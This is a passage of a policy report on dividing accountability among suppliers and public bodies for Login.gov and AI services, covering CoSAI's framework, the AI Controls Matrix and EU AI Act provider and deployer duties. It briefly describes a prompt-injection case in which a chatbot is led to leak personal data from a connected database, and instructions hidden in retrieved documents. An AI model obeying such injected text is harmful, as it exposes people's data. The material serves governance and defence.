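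Customers can now check the certification on Kantara's public list, according to Login.gov's *What Is IAL2?*. A contract notice reproduced by SAM Daily (2025) describes a three-year cycle, with a full assessment followed by two annual reviews. GSA hires the assessor for those reviews, as cloud providers do under FedRAMP. The assessor therefore isn't fully independent, but this arrangement is still far better than GSA vouching for its own service.

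Kantara assessed Login.gov against revision 3 of NIST's guidelines, so the certificate doesn't cover revision 4, which NIST has since issued. In December 2025, compliance with revision 4 was still on Login.gov's roadmap. Neither GSA nor Kantara has done anything wrong here, but an agency that records only "meets IAL2" may not notice that the standard has changed.

### The 2026 mandate

The government now wants agencies to depend on Login.gov much more. Vought (2026), director of the budget office, replaced the 2019 instruction on shared services with *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*. He told agencies to offer Login.gov on public websites where individuals sign in, with exceptions for defence and intelligence. Agencies have two years to finish, according to FedScoop's *OMB issues anticipated memo enforcing Login-dot-gov use* (2026).

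Agencies that need identity checks must also use Login.gov's, unless they determine that it doesn't meet the needs of a particular service, including its level of risk. This exception is clearer than "to the extent available", and it would cover an agency with doubts like those of the IRS. Refusing to offer the sign-in itself is harder, because an agency that can't meet the deadline must explain why to the budget office and include a personal certification from its head, which also goes to Congress.

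Vought says that agencies "remain responsible" for applying appropriate identity controls whether or not they use Login.gov. To do that, they will need evidence from GSA, and fewer of them will have another supplier for comparison. The new rules give them some opportunities to ask for it. GSA must start holding regular meetings with its customers within 90 days, and agencies have 240 days to complete an exercise on digital identity risk, MeriTalk reported. An agency could use the exercise to find out which of its websites rely on the basic check and whether anyone chose it deliberately.

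## Industry matrices for AI systems

Login.gov's customers had one supplier and one promise to check, while a public body that builds on a foundation model may depend on several companies. Technology firms have begun publishing tables that divide the work among these companies. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is a good starting point because it covers the whole chain, from the company that trains the model to the person who uses it.

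The board of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, approved the framework on 26 May 2026. Employees of Cisco, Intel and Meta helped write it, and employees of Google, Amazon and Anthropic reviewed it. CoSAI lists no public body among the writers' and reviewers' employers.

### Five layers and eight roles

The framework divides an AI system into five layers. Applied to GOV.UK Chat, they look roughly like this:

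| Layer | What belongs there | In GOV.UK Chat |
|---|---|---|
| AI business and usage | Policies, legal compliance, training of users | GDS |
| AI information | Data, and rules on what the system may read | GDS and the departments that write the guidance |
| AI application | The software built around the model | The team inside GDS |
| AI platform | The service that runs the model | Amazon |
| AI model provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | Anthropic, and Amazon for Titan |

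CoSAI lists eight roles alongside the layers. It splits the host into two roles, the company that serves the model and the company that supplies the computers. It also separates the people who use a system from the people who govern it. The other four roles are model providers, application developers (called integrators so far), data providers, and suppliers of platforms for building AI agents.

The data provider role is a useful addition because it would cover the departments that write GOV.UK's guidance and make them responsible for the quality of what they supply. Unfortunately, CoSAI leaves this role out when it turns the roles into columns. Most of its detailed tables have five columns, the last headed "End User/Organization". This suits a firm whose own staff use its chatbot, but for GOV.UK Chat it puts citizens who use the service in the same column as the government.

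### The rule of one accountable party

Each component should have exactly one accountable party, which is the rule that project managers apply to RACI charts. The other parties are responsible, supporting or not involved. Here are six of the 17 rows in CoSAI's detailed tables:

| Component | Accountable | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| User training | Deploying organisation | Application developer |
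| Identity and access management | Deploying organisation | Platform provider |
| Content filtering | Model provider | Deploying organisation |
| Application safety systems | Application developer | Deploying organisation |
| Model safety and security systems | Model provider | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Platform provider | – |

Every row has exactly one A, as the rule requires, but that doesn't ensure the A is in the right column, and some of the pairings are odd. For application safety systems, the deployer does the work and the developer answers for it. A council that hires a contractor to build a chatbot would normally want the opposite, since the contractor writes the code and the council answers to its residents. For content filtering, the model provider answers for work that happens in thousands of customers' systems, most of which it can't see.

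### Finished software, platforms and raw infrastructure

As in cloud security, the customer's share of safety duties depends on what it rents. CoSAI gives Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT as examples of finished software. Amazon Bedrock, which GOV.UK Chat uses, is a platform. A customer that runs an openly available model on rented machines is renting only infrastructure.

| Customer's part in | Finished software | Platform | Raw infrastructure |
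|---|---|---|---|
| The application | Configure it and set business rules | Design it, build its safety systems and secure its connections | All of it |
| Running the model | Choose a model, if there is a choice, and set usage limits | Choose a model and decide whether to adjust it | Software, guardrails and monitoring |
| The model itself | None | Evaluate models and choose a supplier | Obtain, license and deploy it, and make it safe |

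The "None" in the last row may be wrong. A council that buys a finished assistant to summarise social workers' notes can't inspect the model, but it can check the summaries against the notes, which nobody else has. CoSAI itself warns that buyers of finished software can see little of how the model behaves.

The framework also has a summary table, which is worse because it assigns some layers to both the customer and the provider. The table covers five layers and four kinds of service (the fourth is a platform for building agents), with an entry for the customer and an entry for the provider in each of the 20 combinations. The provider's entry is always "Provider-managed", which the key defines as the provider owning and operating the layer. In seven combinations, the customer's entry is "Customer-owned", which the key defines as full accountability for the customer, with no default controls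 from the provider. For example, according to the table, if a department rents bare computers, both the department and the provider fully own the department's application.

This is probably a drafting error, because the detailed tables don't repeat it. For raw infrastructure, they assign the application to the customer and only the underlying access controls to the provider. But the summary is in the body of the document and the tables are in an appendix, so a busy manager is likely to copy the summary instead.

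### A chatbot that leaks personal data

CoSAI tests its layers on an example. An attacker uses prompt injection, which means feeding a model text that it treats as an instruction, to get past the guardrails of a customer-facing chatbot. The chatbot then reveals personal data from a database connected to it. Four parties are accountable, each for its own part:

- The model provider answers for how susceptible the model is to prompt injection, and for documenting the weaknesses it knows about.
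- The platform provider answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping customers' processes apart, that limit how far the damage spreads.
- The application developer answers for the guardrails, for checking what users type in, and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could read, and maintaining procedures for incidents.

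The division is meant to replace an argument over whose fault the leak was with a narrower question about which layer's controls failed and who repairs each one. This is an improvement because the developer can close off the database that afternoon without waiting for the model provider to accept any blame.

The four parties aren't equally able to prevent this accident, though. If a model provider has to document its model's known weaknesses, everyone downstream should assume there are some. A chatbot with no access to a database can't leak it, however an attacker words the prompt. On Calabresi's test, the developer and the deployer could usually have avoided this accident at the lowest cost, which a list of four owners somewhat obscures.

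A second table assigns accountability for the different kinds of text that reach a model. On a platform, the customer is accountable for the system instructions and for what users type, and the model provider is accountable for the built-in safety instructions. Accountability for retrieved documents is marked "Shared", which breaks the rule of one accountable party. This is a problem because an attacker can hide instructions in a document that the chatbot later retrieves. GOV.UK Chat reduces this risk by retrieving only GOV.UK pages, but a chatbot that reads letters from the public would need one party to be accountable for their contents.

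### Testing, monitoring and incidents

None of the 17 rows assigns system testing or incident response. Two rows cover monitoring, but only to catch staff who use outside AI tools without permission or against the rules. CoSAI's document instead lists testing, monitoring and incident response in its role descriptions and in lists elsewhere.

| Duty | Who has what | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The model provider validates and attacks the model; the application developer supplies safety tests; a platform customer evaluates models | Who retests the service when the model changes |
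| Monitoring | The company serving the model checks its outputs; users report anomalies | Who reads conversations for wrong answers |
| Incident | The platform provider notifies customers of platform incidents; the deployer's governance team ensures that plans exist and reviews what happened | Who leads when several companies are involved, and who tells the people affected |

The monitoring entry shows the difficulty, because the company that serves a model might recognise a phone number in an answer but cannot tell that the answer describes last year's tax rules. CoSAI excludes that kind of failure, since it limits its scope to security and leaves out safety, fairness, bias detection and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. That scope is reasonable for a security group, but a public body that fills in every row will still have assigned nobody to check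 whether the answers are right.

CoSAI is less careful about this limit in its publicity. When announcing the framework, CoSAI (2026) cited Air Canada, whose chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, as an example of the accountability gaps that the framework addresses, although nobody had attacked the chatbot.

CoSAI's framework comes closest to allocating incident duties in a suggested prompt. CoSAI explains how to turn a language model into a "governance expert" on the framework and gives sample requests. One is to identify who owns detection, containment, removal of the attacker and the lessons afterwards in the case of the leaking chatbot. This could quickly produce a first draft. But two companies in the same chain could get different answers from different models, and neither company's answer would bind the other.

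The framework also sets no penalty for neglecting a duty. CoSAI leaves consequences, liability and the obligation to put things right to contracts and the law, and advises customers to cover them in each supplier's contract. This is probably unavoidable for a voluntary document, but it means the incentive to carry out a duty has to come from outside the framework.

### When the system acts by itself

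An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as changing a record or sending a letter, with limited supervision. CoSAI adapts a scale used for self-driving cars to describe how limited that supervision is.

| Level | What the human does | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything | Provide information |
| 1 | Starts each action | Single steps |
| 2 | Approves plans | Act after approval |
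| 3 | Watches | Act within guardrails |
| 4 | Handles exceptions | Act alone within one domain |
| 5 | Reviews afterwards | Make decisions across domains |

Suppose a council uses an agent for parking permits. At levels 0 and 1, an officer starts every step, and the officer or the council is accountable for what the agent does. At levels 2 and 3, the application developer becomes accountable for the agent's behaviour and has to build the approval step or the guardrails. At levels 4 and 5, the developer shares that accountability with the supplier of the agent platform. The council is still accountable for setting the agent's limits and deciding when a person steps in.

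This move makes sense because an officer who sees only the exceptions can't answer for 300 permits that the agent issued overnight, and the people who built the guardrails know more about them. Level 2 looks a little early for it, since a person still approves each plan. But that approval is only as good as the information on the officer's screen, which the developer designs.

The deployer usually chooses the level, so if moving from level 2 to level 4 shifts accountability to the suppliers, a council has a reason to supervise less. Relying on that shift would also be unwise, because a resident who is wrongly refused a permit will complain to the council. At the top two levels, where the agent has the most freedom, accountability is "shared", which breaks the rule of having one accountable party. For level 5, CoSAI recommends contract clauses that make the platform supplier accountable for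 the results of the agent's decisions. These would help if suppliers agreed to them.

The duties that remain with people are demanding. Somebody has to test the override mechanism every quarter at levels 2 and 3, and the off switch every month or after each deployment at levels 4 and 5. In CoSAI's example intervention plan, an "incident commander" halts an agent about ten seconds after a safety violation. Few councils employ anyone who could do that overnight, so a council that wants a level 4 agent may have to run it only in office hours.

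### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, another industry body, has stayed closer to the FedRAMP method of assigning one control at a time. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes 247 controls in 18 subject areas, up from 243 in the first version. Thirteen of them protect the model itself, for example against tampering or the theft of its weights.

The AI Controls Matrix divides duties among model providers, cloud providers, application providers, customers, and companies that coordinate models with other services. Its first version assigned some controls to the model provider, some to the customer, and some to both, according to Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*.

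One control, for instance, requires an independent assessment at least once a year. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell each provider to hire qualified assessors, keep them independent of the team that built the system, and cover the parts it is responsible for. A customer can check all of this by asking for the report. However, the guidelines separate duties by role less than they appear to. For this control, the instructions for model providers repeat the ones for all providers. For the control on audit policies, they add that the policy must cover matters such as the choice of training data and model validation.

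The matrix has a control for testing the response to AI incidents, which CoSAI's detailed tables lack. It also comes with a 320-item questionnaire. A supplier can publish its own answers in the Alliance's registry, which counts as Level 1, or obtain an outside audit for Level 2. After Login.gov, a public body should care a good deal about whether a supplier has been audited or has only assessed itself.

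Buyers could also misread the comparison with the EU AI Act. Bregkou reports "no gap" for 50 of the 247 controls, a partial gap for 112 and a full gap for 85. A gap means the matrix covers something the Act doesn't, such as the physical security of data centres, so the figures don't show how much of the Act a supplier would satisfy by meeting every control.

### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft's simpler model has three layers: the platform that runs the AI, the application, and usage. Security duties generally belong to whoever performs the task. Microsoft's diagram places user training, access, data security, and data governance in the usage layer. Even customers of finished software must manage how they use it and secure their data.

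Microsoft's responsibility model is easier to remember than one with eight roles, and a small council might actually use it. But it divides duties only between Microsoft and the customer. It has no separate role for another company that trained the AI model, although that company may be the only one able to correct a fault in it. Microsoft now has a second responsibility model for agents, which makes the scheme more complicated.

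Microsoft also advises organisations to start with finished products such as its own Copilot, because this minimises the responsibility and expertise they need. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice, but it is probably right for many small public bodies, which would struggle to build their own safety systems. Having fewer formal duties does not make their remaining risks smaller. Amazon had published no responsibility model specifically for AI when CoSAI finished its framework.

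### What providers publish

CoSAI lists the minimum evidence that a customer should request from each kind of provider. A model provider should supply a model card (a summary of the model's intended uses and test results), documentation of its training data, bias evaluations, the results of simulated attacks and an inventory of software components. A platform provider should supply an independent audit report, a summary of its penetration tests and commitments on incident response.

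*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much of this kind of information they make public, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. Several indicators correspond closely to a model provider's duties in a matrix, including whether the company publishes a log of changes to the model, discloses major security incidents, and offers developers protection against attacks. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic. Two people scored each indicator independently, agreeing 89% of the time, and the companies could then contest the results.

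The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic and Amazon were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Microsoft declined to take part.

| Subject | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Data, computing power and other inputs | 34 | 9.2 |
| The model, its risks and its release | 30 | 13.8 |
| Use, monitoring and effects after release | 36 | 17.8 |

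The average had been 58 in 2024, but companies have cut back on disclosure less than the fall suggests, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several stricter. Some companies did stop publishing information they had published before. The low average matters more than the decline. Companies disclosed training data documentation, which CoSAI tells customers to request, less than most other information. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate the model, so customers can't tell whether a good score reflects the model's ability or training on the answers.

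The record for agents is even patchier. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected 45 pieces of information on each of 30 widely used agents from public documents and correspondence with developers, without testing the agents. Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, and the researchers found nothing public for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23 agents.

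Agents for business workflows, the kind a public body would be most likely to buy, had the highest share of blank safety entries, at 66%. Companies whose platforms let customers build their own agents typically offered guardrails as optional extras and said little about built-in protection. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, had undergone a penetration test, but HubSpot did not describe the method or results. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on such a platform as a joint product in which neither side can fully see the other's part, which is another instance of the accountability horizon.

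The findings on control are more worrying for anyone relying on CoSAI's tables, which treat immediate human intervention as a critical requirement. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found no documented way to stop another four, which could act autonomously. Twelve of the 30 either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit.

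Both indexes count only public information, so a missing document doesn't prove that a developer skipped a test. Both also describe products from 2025, and companies have since replaced some of them. A large customer such as GDS can probably get more information privately, while a small council has to rely mostly on the public record. Only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments when the researchers asked them to check their entries.

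### Who answers for the outcome

Supporters of these matrices argue from experience of working without them. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* describes what happened when researchers at its author's company reported flaws in several AI tools. The flaws let outsiders steal data or corrupt a system's stored memories. AI vendors almost universally replied, "It's not our problem." They accepted responsibility for the model but not for prompt injection, user error or weaknesses in browsers. The article gives no count and names no vendor, so it is weak evidence of how common such replies are. But one would expect such replies from companies that have never agreed on a boundary, and with one in place researchers would at least know whom to contact.

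ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, compares the model provider to a car manufacturer, the application platform to a dealer and the customer to a driver, who is responsible for speeding or causing an accident. On this view, customers must check a model's output and take responsibility for it. The comparison understates the provider's responsibility, because a driver can see the road and carmakers don't usually replace the engine of a car already in use, whereas a provider can change a model while the customer's application stays the same.

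The main objection to the matrices is that the public will judge the organisation that deployed the system by what happened, however the duties were divided. For example, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate entity, but a Canadian tribunal still ordered the airline to pay a passenger $812.02. CoSAI blames the episode on the airline's failure to decide who was responsible for the chatbot's promises. That may be right, but even a perfect matrix wouldn't have changed the ruling. The passenger had dealt with Air Canada and had no reason to care who built each part of the system.

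Suppliers often describe a similar division of duties. According to SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, Microsoft provides the tools for observing and controlling agents in Agent 365, and the customer configures them, defines what agents may do and "owns the outcomes". SoftwareOne calls this reasonable but warns customers not to accept it as settled. The warning is sound, because it is fair to make customers own outcomes only to the extent that they can influence them, and they can't fix a fault in the model by changing the configuration.

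The objection is right about who faces the public, and it applies more strongly to a public body than to an airline, since people who need a permit or a benefit can't get it elsewhere. The matrix is still useful, because a department that has to apologise for a leak also needs the model provider to repair its part and hand over the evidence. Whether the provider must do so depends on the contract. CoSAI's timetable allows customers one month to add responsibility matrices to their suppliers' contracts. A large department might manage that, given more time. A council that has clicked to accept standard terms almost certainly couldn't, so a matrix would help it most before it buys, while it can still choose a different supplier or decide not to connect the database.

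## The EU AI Act's division between provider and deployer

An industry matrix is binding only once two parties write it into a contract. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides many of the same duties by law, and a party that neglects its share can face regulatory action and a fine. The Act is long, but it is fairly easy to read as a matrix because it assigns nearly every duty to a named role.

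Most of the duties that matter to a public body don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so public bodies have about a year to prepare.

### Three roles

The Act calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model". The company that develops one and puts it on the market is its provider, so Anthropic is a model provider under the Act too.

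Most other duties concern high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as lifts, and the rest have sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples including scoring exams, sorting CVs and controlling access to essential public services. The system provider is the body that develops such a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or starts using it under its own name. The legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, expressly includes public authorities. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority.

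Under the Act, the host is just one of the third parties that may supply a system provider, and has no role of its own. The integrator's role depends on whose name is on the product. A contractor that sells a housing tool to 30 councils under its own brand is the system provider, and the councils are deployers. If the same contractor builds a tool for one council to run under the council's name, the council is the provider, even if its staff wrote none of the code.

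The Act assigns duties according to three roles. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the supply chain into four, which is closer to how the industry works because it separates firms that train an existing model further from those that build applications on it.

### The Act as a matrix

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the whole Act with the 2026 amendments. The main duties in the amended text are these:

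| Duty | Model provider | System provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Document the model's tests (Art. 53); evaluate and attack models with systemic risk (Art. 55) | Manage risks and test the system (Art. 9); assess its conformity (Art. 43) | Public bodies: assess the effect on people's rights (Art. 27) |
| Monitoring | Keep assessing systemic risks (Art. 55) | Follow a monitoring plan (Art. 72); keep logs (Art. 19) | Supervise and monitor use; keep logs (Art. 26) |
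| Incidents | For models with systemic risk, report to the AI Office (Art. 55) | Correct the fault, report it and investigate (Arts. 20 and 73) | Tell the provider, then the regulator; suspend risky use (Art. 26) |
| Information | Document the model for system providers (Art. 53) | Write instructions for use (Art. 13) | Tell people that the system is used in decisions about them (Art. 26) |

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises foundation models. Every model provider must give it technical documentation on request, including the model's evaluation results, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*. The heavier duties in the first column apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of these models look for large-scale dangers, such as a model's ability to help somebody make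 a weapon. A council would learn very little from those tests about whether a tool treats housing applicants fairly.

The system provider has to test for that. It sets its measures and thresholds in advance, tests the system before release, and carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For nearly all the uses in Annex III, except some biometric systems, the provider checks its own system without an outside assessor. This is weaker than FedRAMP's method and uncomfortably like GSA vouching for Login.gov, although here the provider must sign a declaration of conformity and can be fined for breaking the rules.

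Public bodies have their own evaluation duty. *Article 27* of the EU AI Act requires them to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first deploy most kinds of Annex III system. The assessment covers how and how often they will use the system, which groups it will affect, what harm it could do, who will supervise it, and what happens if the harm occurs. They must send the results to the regulator. The assessment is useful, but it is a written exercise that a council could complete without running the system.

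*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the rights assessment is a minimum standard that member states may exceed, whereas the duties of system providers are fully harmonised so that products can circulate freely. On that reading, a government could require its councils to do more thorough checks but could not impose extra duties on the companies that supply them.

### Logs and incidents

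The system provider must monitor how its system performs throughout the system's life by collecting and analysing data, some of which the deployer supplies. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the deployer to assign supervision to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

The Act requires deployers and system providers each to keep only the logs under their own control. If logs are on a host's servers and neither party controls them, the Act doesn't clearly require anyone to keep them. The Commerce Department's trouble with Microsoft's missing logs suggests that a public body should specify in its contract who must keep them.

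The incident rules are more exact than anything in CoSAI's tables. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A deployer that identifies one must immediately tell the system provider, and then any importer or distributor and the national regulator. The provider must report to the regulator as soon as it finds that the system caused or probably caused the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the final reporting deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer became aware of the incident.

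| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement affecting people in several countries | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The first report can be incomplete, which is sensible because a council may know that something is wrong long before anyone knows why. After reporting, the provider has to investigate and correct the fault. It must tell the regulator before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The regulator has seven days to take appropriate measures.

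If the deployer can't reach the provider, the reporting rules apply to the deployer instead. These articles don't require anyone to tell the people who were harmed. Data protection law may require it if personal data leaked, but if a faulty tool ranked an applicant too low, the applicant might never find out.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways a deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system. The deployer can put its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A contract can leave the duties with the original provider only in the first case.

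The third way is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose a housing office buys a general AI assistant to draft letters, and a manager later tells staff to paste in applications and ask which families should get priority. The office has arguably become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to carry out a conformity assessment, even though nobody has changed the software.

The company that supplied the assistant is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, specifies that this help includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and how the system fails, and access for testing. However, the company owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.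 One sentence in its terms could be enough, so a cautious supplier has good reason to include one.

A separate rule covers anyone who supplies a part of a high-risk system. The supplier and the system provider must have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Since the amendments, the rule expressly covers suppliers of AI models. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms for these agreements. The list of things those terms are for is still "tools, services, components or processes", as the amendments didn't add AI models to it.

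Training a model further can also make a firm the provider of a new model, but only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models. The guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. A firm that can't find out the original figure uses a third of 10^25 calculations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other.

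### What the Code of Practice adds

Model providers can show how they comply with the Act by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic and Amazon have signed it.

Signatories agree to fill in a standard form about each model and to pass part of it on to system providers. That part covers the model's intended and prohibited uses, the kinds and maximum size of input it accepts, what system providers need to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. Only regulators receive the amount of computing power used in training. Neither the part for system providers nor Annex XII of the Act, which lists what they must receive, includes test results.

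Signatories to the Code also promise to supply, on request, any further information a system provider needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. They must normally do so within 14 days, subject to protection of their trade secrets. This is probably the Code's most useful promise for a public body, provided that somebody there knows what to ask.

Under the Code, providers of models with systemic risk also undertake to tell their customers how to report serious incidents to the provider. A known address for complaints could have helped with Anthropic's routing fault, though that fault would hardly have counted as a serious incident.

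Signing has a limited legal effect. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, notes that a company is presumed to comply only if it follows a harmonised standard, which is an official technical standard that the EU recognises for this purpose. No such standard existed for general-purpose models, and the Commission had not yet asked for one.

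### A council ranks housing applicants

Suppose a city council in Ireland has 5,000 households waiting for social housing and wants to use a foundation model to help rank them. A contractor trains the model further on 20,000 past applications and builds a tool around it. The council runs the tool under its own name.

The tool is almost certainly high-risk. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential assistance and services, or to grant them, and the Act's recitals (its explanatory notes) mention housing assistance. The Act exempts some tools that do only a narrow or preparatory task, but never one that profiles people. Ranking families by their personal circumstances is profiling. The Commission's guidelines on classification, which could settle any remaining doubt, were in draft when Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) described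 them in July 2026.

The extra training doesn't make the council a model provider. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per token (a fragment of text) for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). If the model has 70 billion parameters and the applications total 40 million tokens, at 2,000 tokens each, one pass through them takes 6 × 70 billion × 40 million, or about 1.7 × 10^19 calculations. Even the lowest threshold for becoming a provider, a third of 10^23 calculations, is about 2,000 times higher.

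But the council is the system provider, because that role depends on the tool's purpose and the name it runs under. It would be the provider even if the contractor had used an unmodified model with a one-page instruction to rank applicants.

The council therefore has to meet the provider's duties before launch. It needs a risk management system, technical documentation and a quality management system. It has to test the tool, perhaps by comparing its rankings with experienced officers' rankings of past applicants, and by checking whether it ranks disabled people or particular ethnic groups lower than it should. The council then carries out the conformity assessment, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the full list of duties from Article 16.

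As the deployer, the council must also assess the tool's effect on applicants' rights, tell them that it uses the tool, and supervise the rankings. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists housing among the services that the rights assessment is meant to cover.

Much of the Act's protection comes from the provider and deployer being separate parties. The provider has to satisfy a customer, and the deployer has to report problems to somebody who can fix them. When the council has both roles, it assesses its own product, writes instructions for itself and reports incidents to itself. The national regulator can still inspect the council's work, but no outsider has to approve this kind of system before launch.

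Suppose that a year later the model provider replaces the model with a newer version, and the tool starts ranking applicants with foreign surnames lower. EU law forbids racial discrimination in housing, so this could well be a serious incident. The council should suspend the tool and report to the regulator within 15 days of discovering the problem. The regulator then has to inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights.

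The council also has to find the cause. It has the applications and the rankings, but to compare the two versions it needs access to the old model, which the model provider may have withdrawn. The rule against altering the system during an investigation binds the council, but the council can't stop the model provider from changing the model. The council's written agreement with the provider should therefore require the provider to give notice before each change and keep the old version available for some months afterwards.

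If the contractor sold the finished tool under its own brand, it would have the provider's duties and the council could concentrate on using the tool properly. That is probably the better arrangement for most councils. They would still have to follow the instructions for use and avoid putting their own name on the tool unless a contract keeps the provider's duties with the contractor.

### What applies in December 2026

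The timetable has changed enough that older guides to the Act are unreliable.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce those duties with fines; most of the Act's remaining rules apply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including the housing tool |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
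| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities were already using |

The model provider's duties are in force, but most of the duties on the other two parties do not yet apply. The articles on monitoring plans and incident reports have formally applied since August 2026, but they cover only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems doesn't apply until December 2027. Until then, the council would have to answer for a faulty housing tool only if the tool broke some other law, such as the rules on data protection or discrimination.

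The last row gives public bodies an awkward incentive to launch early. A council that launches its tool in November 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, while one that launches a month later has to comply from the first day. The council loses this grace period if it significantly changes the tool's design. The 2026 amendments don't settle whether replacing the model counts as such a change, and a tool built on somebody else's model is unlikely to keep the same one for nearly three years.

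The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on serious incidents by August 2025, but published only a draft that September. The draft also covers the provider's duty to investigate, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written its own *Serious incident guideline*, which sets out what providers and regulators should each do and makes incident handling part of the provider's quality management system.

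The Commission must also write guidelines on Article 25 and, since the amendments, on the deployer's duties in Article 26. In writing them, it must pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities. The Act sets no deadline for these guidelines. Guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, three months before system providers will need it.

Technical standards are later still. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. Without the others, the council has to decide for itself what level of accuracy is "appropriate" for ranking homeless families.

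### Criticisms and the Commission's answers

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes AI value chains as often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles. Even the housing tool, a simple case, involves a council, a contractor, a host and a model provider. The contractor knows most about how the tool works, but under the Act it is only one of the council's suppliers.

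Deployers also get less information about the model than system providers do. The model provider has to document its model for companies that build systems with it, but not for deployers. A council that buys a finished tool is entitled to the system provider's instructions, and anything more depends on its contract. The system provider may itself know little about the model, because model providers disclose so little.

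The 2026 amendments deal with part of this. They explicitly name failure modes and technical access, and they allow fines for breaking the rules on helping new providers and on written agreements. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That gives a model provider a reason to respond to a council's request. But the provider can still refuse to sell, and a small customer can't do much about an agreement that promises little.

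The other main complaint is that the provider's role can fall to bodies that are unable to carry it out. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly give the EU more time. The Commission justified the amendments by saying that consultations during 2025 had revealed implementation challenges. According to the final text, late standards and slow national authorities made compliance harder than expected. Those are good reasons for a delay, but a council that has no AI engineers in 2026 may still have none in 2027.

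Some of the relief in the amendments also excludes public bodies. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, but councils can't because they aren't companies. Councils do benefit from a rule that a quality management system should be proportionate to the size of the organisation. The Commission's narrow test for model modifiers also helps, because it spares councils duties they could not perform.

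Deployers may not realise how many duties the Act gives them. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a consultant who prepares organisations for the Act reports that many regard compliance as "the vendor's job". This is one person's experience, mainly with businesses, but American agencies made the same mistake with their cloud logs. Public bodies may face lighter penalties for it, because each country decides how far its regulators can fine them.

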